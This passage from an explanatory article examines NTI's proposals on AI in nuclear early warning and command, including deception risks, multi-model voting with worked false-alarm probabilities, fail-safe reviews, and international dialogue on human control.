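Shaw and colleagues base the report on interviews with 32 experts on nuclear security and technology. The 32 include Lin, Hruby and Winnefeld, as well as some of NTI's own leaders, among them Ernest Moniz, its chief executive at the time, and Ray Rothrock, who helped fund the study and whom the board has since chosen as chair. The report describes the range of answers without claiming a consensus, and often attributes a point to one person or to "several" without giving a count. The interviews therefore help identify dangers but cannot show how likely each one is.

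One danger is that an adversary could deceive the president by combining social media campaigns, cyberattacks on sensors, poisoned data and physical attacks that blind key systems. The aim might be to provoke retaliation for an attack that had not happened, to make the president doubt a report of a real one, or to convince the president that US forces were unready or disloyal. Several interviewees feared "good decisions based on bad information".

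Deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings of real people, could add to the confusion if they reached a leader through unsecured media. A fake video would not by itself produce a satellite warning or a radar track, and the official conferences run over secure lines. Deepfakes therefore seem more likely to influence a president's beliefs in the days before a warning than to pass for the warning itself. A president who already expects an attack may be less inclined to question an alarm.

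The people around the president are targets too. Phones, apps and online services leave a trail of data, which Shaw and colleagues call "digital exhaust". An adversary could use it to identify missile crews or other staff and send each of them messages tailored to distract, deceive or blackmail them. Existing security checks exclude people who seem unreliable or open to blackmail, but Shaw and colleagues think these checks are poorly suited to an adversary who looks for weaknesses in people who have already passed them.

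As evidence, they cite psychological research. They write that a computer model could predict a person's behaviour better than a spouse could after observing as few as 500 social media actions, but the research's title refers to judgements of personality. Judging someone's personality is very different from making a trained officer act against orders. Distraction or harassment seems a more serious risk, and could weaken a crew without controlling what it does.

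### Polished briefings

AI could also mislead a president without an attacker's involvement. During a nuclear alert, the president has to choose quickly among prepared options that may be unfamiliar. One expert warned that a language model could instantly produce a detailed, polished briefing, and that the president might assume from its quality that staff had weighed the information carefully. This is a form of automation bias in which the leader may not realise that a machine wrote the briefing.

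Hruby and Miller's proposed declaration on non-nuclear options would give the president more choices, but it would not show whether anyone had checked the facts behind them. A label stating which parts a machine wrote, and who had checked them against the original reports, would address that problem more directly. It would also take staff time, which may be scarce during an attack.

### Synthetic data and voting among models

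Shaw and colleagues would allow AI in early warning. Many of their interviewees thought that more sensors and faster analysis could reduce false alarms. But the software would depend partly on synthetic data, and one expert called for great care in creating and validating that data. Shaw and colleagues suggest starting with standards and safeguards for it. Rival states could then discuss the standards in talks on reducing nuclear risk, and might find this easier than revealing their warning systems.

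They also propose a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct models would assess the evidence and the system would combine their results by voting. Suppose, for illustration, that three models each have a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given situation, and that the system issues a warning only if at least two agree. If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly two models are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.01³. The total chance of a false warning is therefore about 0.03%.

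| How the models make errors | Chance of a false warning |
|---|---|
| One model working alone | 1% |
| Two of three must agree, and errors are independent | about 0.03% |
| Two of three must agree, and a tenth of each model's errors come from a cause that fools all three | about 0.12% |
| Two of three must agree, and all three always err together | 1% |

Voting among the models makes false warnings more than 30 times rarer in the best case, but a few shared errors remove much of the benefit. If the models always fail together, voting does not reduce false warnings. Models could share errors because their developers used the same synthetic data, or because they all receive the same faulty input, such as data from the NORAD training tape of 1979.

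The American rule on using two kinds of sensor guards against this problem at an earlier stage. Several models that interpret one satellite's data cannot replace a radar. The multi-model rule would therefore be most useful alongside separate sensors. Engineers would have to test both how often each model fails and how often the models fail on the same cases.

Requiring all three models to agree would reduce false warnings but miss more real attacks. If the models' errors were independent, a false warning would occur only once in a million cases. But if each model also had a 1% chance of missing a real attack, the system would miss about 3% of them, compared with about 0.03% under the two-of-three rule. People have to decide how to balance false alarms against missed attacks before a crisis begins, when they choose the voting rule.

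### What NTI asks Congress to do

Shaw and colleagues recommend that Congress create a National Security Commission on Nuclear Security Innovation, modelled on the AI commission whose advice preceded the 2022 pledge. It would recommend new technology, diplomacy and partnerships with companies, and examine attacks on the people and networks that run nuclear forces.

They also want Congress to involve private companies more in nuclear security. Their suggestions include a unit to speed up the adoption of commercial technology and an accelerator modelled on the US military's Space Development Agency. They argue that the United States is set to spend $1.2 trillion to $1.7 trillion on replacing weapons designed for the last century without carefully considering what preventing nuclear war now requires.

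The emphasis on speed is hard to reconcile with the caution in NTI's earlier work. Hruby and Miller wanted extensive testing before AI entered nuclear systems, and they quoted a warning from Paul Scharre, an expert on military autonomy, that rushing AI into service could cause a "race to the bottom" on safety. Faster purchasing might be reasonable for tools that protect staff from online manipulation, where a failure would usually be recoverable. But Shaw and colleagues do not explain how an accelerator would leave enough time to test software that helps judge whether an attack is under way.

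## Fail-safe reviews and international dialogue

Besides the commission it wants from Congress, NTI asks every nuclear-armed state to conduct a fail-safe review of its own nuclear systems. NTI's programme page, *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, describes this as a periodic, comprehensive review that identifies vulnerabilities and strengthens practical measures against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A state can carry one out without negotiating with anyone.

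### How a review works

Congress required the most recent American review by law, and the Secretary of Defense had to arrange for an independent team to conduct it. The team was to examine the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3, and the systems that detect and assess an attack. According to NTI's fact sheet *The Fail-Safe Review*, the aim was to find steps the United States could take against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use, including use after a false warning.

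NTI wanted the reviewers to work at a suitable level of secrecy and to draw on scientists and private companies as well as government experts. It also wanted the president to set the direction and Congress to oversee the results. Reviewers can only recommend changes, and the president, the Pentagon and Congress decide which to adopt and fund.

The changes can go well beyond equipment. Steven Andreasen, a former White House arms control official who advises NTI, gives examples in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (2024). The United States could promise never to use nuclear weapons first, limit the president's sole authority to order their use, or fit missiles with a device that destroys them after a mistaken launch. Such a device would let leaders correct an error they cannot correct today, but an enemy who obtained the destruct code might be able to stop a real retaliation.

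NTI lists three familiar safeguards as examples of fail-safe measures:

- Permissive action links are coded locks. A crew cannot fire the weapon until someone has activated the device with its code.
- Arm/safe switches are physical switches that prevent a detonation even if other safety steps fail.
- The two-person rule means that nobody is able to launch or detonate a weapon alone.

These safeguards work against a thief, an accident or a rogue officer, but they would not stop a president who ordered retaliation because of a false alarm. The order would be genuine, the codes would be correct, and both crew members would be doing their duty. AI could make this kind of mistake more likely, so a review concerned with AI has to examine the warnings and advice that lead to such an order.

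### The American reviews

In the early 1990s Sam Nunn, then chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, pressed for an outside review of nuclear command and control. Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, chose Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, to lead an advisory committee. Andreasen writes that its 1992 report contained more than 50 steps to prevent unauthorised, accidental or mistaken use. NTI says the government later implemented important improvements, but does not say how many. The United States then went three decades without a similar review.

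Nunn took up the idea again at NTI. *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, from the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network of former officials and experts, traces the present campaign to a speech he gave in March 2020 for the 50th anniversary of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). He proposed that all nuclear-armed states conduct reviews. Nunn and Ernest Moniz then argued for the reviews in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2020 and in *The Washington Post* in November 2021. Congress passed the requirement for an American review in December 2021.

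NTI says it worked with Congress to bring this about, which is believable given Nunn's part in the first review and the timing of the campaign.

It is not entirely clear how closely the second review had to follow the first. According to NTI's fact sheet, the law required a federal advisory committee, which must follow set rules on membership and openness. But the passage Andreasen quotes from the law calls only for an independent review conducted "in a manner similar to" Kirkpatrick's.

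The Pentagon committed to the review in October 2022. NTI reports that the review ended in 2024 and that Congress received a briefing. NTI and its partners do not say what the reviewers found or recommended, whether the Pentagon agreed, or whether the reviewers examined AI at all. By contrast, a version of the 1992 report is available online.

No other nuclear-armed state appears to have announced a review of this kind. NTI has good reason to publicise any such review, and it names only the American one. Other governments may well inspect their systems in secret. NTI also lists among its results that nuclear-armed states "recognize fail-safe reviews as a global risk reduction priority", but a state can do that without carrying out a review.

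### The February 2026 statement

In February 2026 NTI issued a joint appeal, *Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use of a Nuclear Weapon*, with three of its partners abroad (the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group, the European Leadership Network and the Asia-Pacific network) and the Grandview Institution, a Chinese think tank. Its 75 signatories call on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards. They also urge the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) to consider a joint statement supporting fail-safe measures, timed for the treaty's review conference that April.

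The signatories warn that AI in attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making could increase the risk of nuclear use. They do not propose any rule specifically for AI.

Many signatories have held very senior posts. They include Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; John Scarlett, a former head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service; Jehangir Karamat, a former chief of Pakistan's army; and Amit Sharma, a former commander of India's nuclear forces. The two Chinese signatories are Shen Dingli, formerly of Fudan University, and Ren Libo, Grandview's president. None of the signatories is listed with a current post in the government or armed forces of a nuclear-armed state, and nobody from Israel or North Korea signed.

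The only signatory listed under Russia is Aleksandra Khramova, an independent researcher whose entry reads "Russia/Greece". Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister, was one of the Euro-Atlantic group's five leaders when it made a similar appeal in February 2023, but he is not among the 2026 signatories.

The request has also become softer. In 2023 the group called on all nuclear-armed states to conduct internal reviews. The 2026 signatories ask for stronger safeguards and say the process "could include" reviews. The softer wording may have made it easier for people from China, India and Pakistan to sign.

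The NPT conference ended without an agreed outcome, and the joint statement does not appear to have followed. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, writes in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that the five states are divided over how, and even whether, to reduce nuclear risks.

### Talks with other nuclear-armed states

Since May 2024 NTI has supported workshops on fail-safe measures, with a grant from the Peter G. Peterson Foundation. The Asia-Pacific network held them with partners in China, India and Pakistan, and the European network with partners in France and Britain. NTI says that officials and experts from all five countries took part. The networks, however, describe their partners as non-governmental. Both accounts can be accurate if think tanks organised the meetings and some officials attended, but such a workshop does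 not commit a government to anything.

Each workshop produced a summary that its participants agreed on. The European Leadership Network also lists a paper on how to translate "fail-safe" into Chinese, which suggests that the organisers could not assume everyone understood the term the same way.

The networks have published work on AI alongside the workshops. In 2024 the European network published a framework by Belen Bianco and Rishi Paul that states could use to assess new technologies in their own nuclear command systems. Alexandra Bell, an American diplomat, spoke at an event about the framework during preparatory talks for the NPT conference. In 2025 Sameer Patil and Rahul Rawat wrote a brief for the Asia-Pacific network on AI in nuclear systems and the risk of escalation. These publications show that AI is on the networks' agenda, but they do not record what Chinese or Pakistani participants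 said about it.

NTI's contacts with Chinese experts are better documented than its contacts with Russians. NTI promoted fail-safe reviews in Beijing in 2025. On 2 April 2026 it held a roundtable for 25 experts and officials, where Tianjiao Jiang, a Chinese specialist in nuclear policy and new technology, spoke about the obstacles to US–Chinese talks on nuclear weapons and AI. The fail-safe programme lists no workshop with Russia, whose arsenal is one of the two largest. Ivanov's role in 2023 is the clearest sign of Russian involvement.

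### Williams's case for reviewing AI

The latest version of the proposal comes from Isabelle Williams, a senior director at NTI. In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), an essay published on 17 September, she argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier safety reviews:

- Systems behave largely as their designers intended.
- Human judgement remains central to decisions.
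- Engineers can adequately test and validate the technology.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 showed that the first assumption was never entirely safe. Investigators were able to trace those alarms to a training tape and a faulty chip, but if a machine-learning system fails, they may be unable to find the cause or to know whether they have fixed it.

The assumption about human judgement becomes doubtful when AI prepares the information. Williams writes that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders depended on AI assessments, or if AI had sped events up so much that people needed it to keep pace. The two-person rule has the same weakness, because two officers who read the same AI summary are relying on a single source of information when they sign.

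Shanahan, the retired general, supports Williams on testing. In his 2025 article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he wrote that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis. He considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient.

Williams also thinks the debate focuses too much on command and control. AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, all of which can affect how leaders interpret a warning or an adversary's intentions. Kimball quotes testimony that supports her view. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret vast streams of data. He did not say which of those streams, if any, feed into the assessment of an attack.

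Shanahan distinguishes nuclear command and control, which is the exercise of authority over nuclear forces, from NC3, which also includes the hardware and software that make this possible. The distinction could help reviewers because AI can affect the two differently. Engineers might find every component of NC3 working properly while a commander's judgement has come to depend on an AI tool outside it.

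Williams says governments first need to understand where and how they are using AI and what weaknesses it may create. A review would probably have to start with an inventory that traces information in the president's briefing back to its sources, including conventional military systems and commercial suppliers. Reviewers could then feed false or unfamiliar data into the tools and see whether trained staff notice the resulting errors under time pressure. They would also need to know who can change a model after it enters service.

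A review team would need experts in both nuclear forces and advanced AI, and qualified people would be hard to find. Williams notes that most people who build frontier AI know little about how nuclear forces work, and that many of the officers and officials responsible for those forces know just as little about advanced AI. The AI experts might come from companies that sell to the Pentagon, which would make it harder to call the review independent.

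### What a state gains by acting alone

The case for unilateral reviews has strengthened as treaties have failed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, offers little hope of rebuilding that kind of arms control among three nuclear "peers" with unresolved disputes. But it suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear field may have better prospects than other nuclear or AI agreements. If so, states that settle for private reviews may be missing a chance to reach such agreements.

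Secrecy seriously limits what reviews can achieve, but it does not make them useless. If the United States finds and repairs a fault that could have caused a mistaken launch, people in Russia and China are safer whether or not they hear about it. But a Chinese planner who worries about American AI would worry as much after a secret review as before it, and might still build more missiles or put them on higher alert.

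Publishing a full review would give attackers a list of weaknesses, but a government could publish the questions its reviewers asked, the number of recommendations it accepted and the date of the next review. Rivals could not verify this information, but they could ask about it in talks. The February signatories hope that national reviews will encourage dialogue in this way.

Secrecy also weakens domestic pressure on the Pentagon. Congress received a briefing on the 2024 review, so some members can ask the Pentagon what it has done, but outside experts and voters cannot.

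The pace of AI is a harder problem. The two American reviews were 32 years apart, and the second took at least two years to complete after the law passed. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the Pentagon committed to that review. Even a review every five years would miss several generations of models. A standing rule against installing or updating a model in a sensitive role without new tests would offer better protection, and a periodic review could check whether staff had followed it.

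### Rules, reports and audits

Other proposals would put more specific obligations on governments. In *AI and Nuclear Command*, published in the Arms Control Association's journal in November 2026, Darryl Scarborough argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. NTI's reviews do not require such agreements.

Such safeguards might include the automated "firebreaks" that Kimball proposed earlier in the year, which would block any AI action that could lead to nuclear use or escalation without human approval. He added independent audits to his proposals in a September editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026).

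| Kimball's proposal | What it could prevent | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority | A software error that leads directly to a launch | A false warning that persuades a president to order one |
| Do not use AI to choose nuclear targets, before or during a war | A list of strikes that no planner has worked through | AI errors in the intelligence that human planners use |
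| Report regularly to a standing group of government experts | Rivals knowing nothing about each other's use of AI | False or incomplete reports |
| Allow independent audits | Safeguards that exist only on paper | Changes made after the auditors leave |

The rule on targets conflicts with NTI's earlier work, because Hruby and Miller thought AI could help leaders compare responses. Kimball's version is easier to check, because an auditor can more easily establish whether a program selects targets than whether officers trust it too much. A state could separate warning from launch on its own, perhaps because a fail-safe review had recommended it.

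Reports and audits require more cooperation than the largest nuclear powers have shown. The United States and Russia voted against the 2025 UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, which urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies for putting human control into practice. Both nevertheless addressed the subject in their national reports to the NPT conference. Russia, which had made no comparable pledge before, wrote in May 2026 that human judgement plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs and called this approach "an immutable constant". The United States repeated its promise to keep a human in the loop. States could use the same reports to say whether they have conducted a fail-safe review, without creating a new institution.

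An article in War on the Rocks proposes that states replace general promises of human oversight with an agreed numerical limit on the acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear launch. States would judge their systems against this limit, much as regulators do for civil nuclear safety. A government could then compare a system that uses AI with the one it replaces.

Showing that a system meets the limit is difficult. Suppose the limit were a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accidental launch each year. If the risk is constant and each year is independent, it would take about 30,000 years without an accidental launch to show with 95% confidence that the true risk is lower. The roughly 80 years since 1945 rule out only a worldwide risk above about 4% a year. Engineers would therefore have to estimate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts. They can measure those rates for sensors and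 switches, but they can only guess the rate for an AI model judging a kind of attack that has never happened, and they would have to guess again after every major update.
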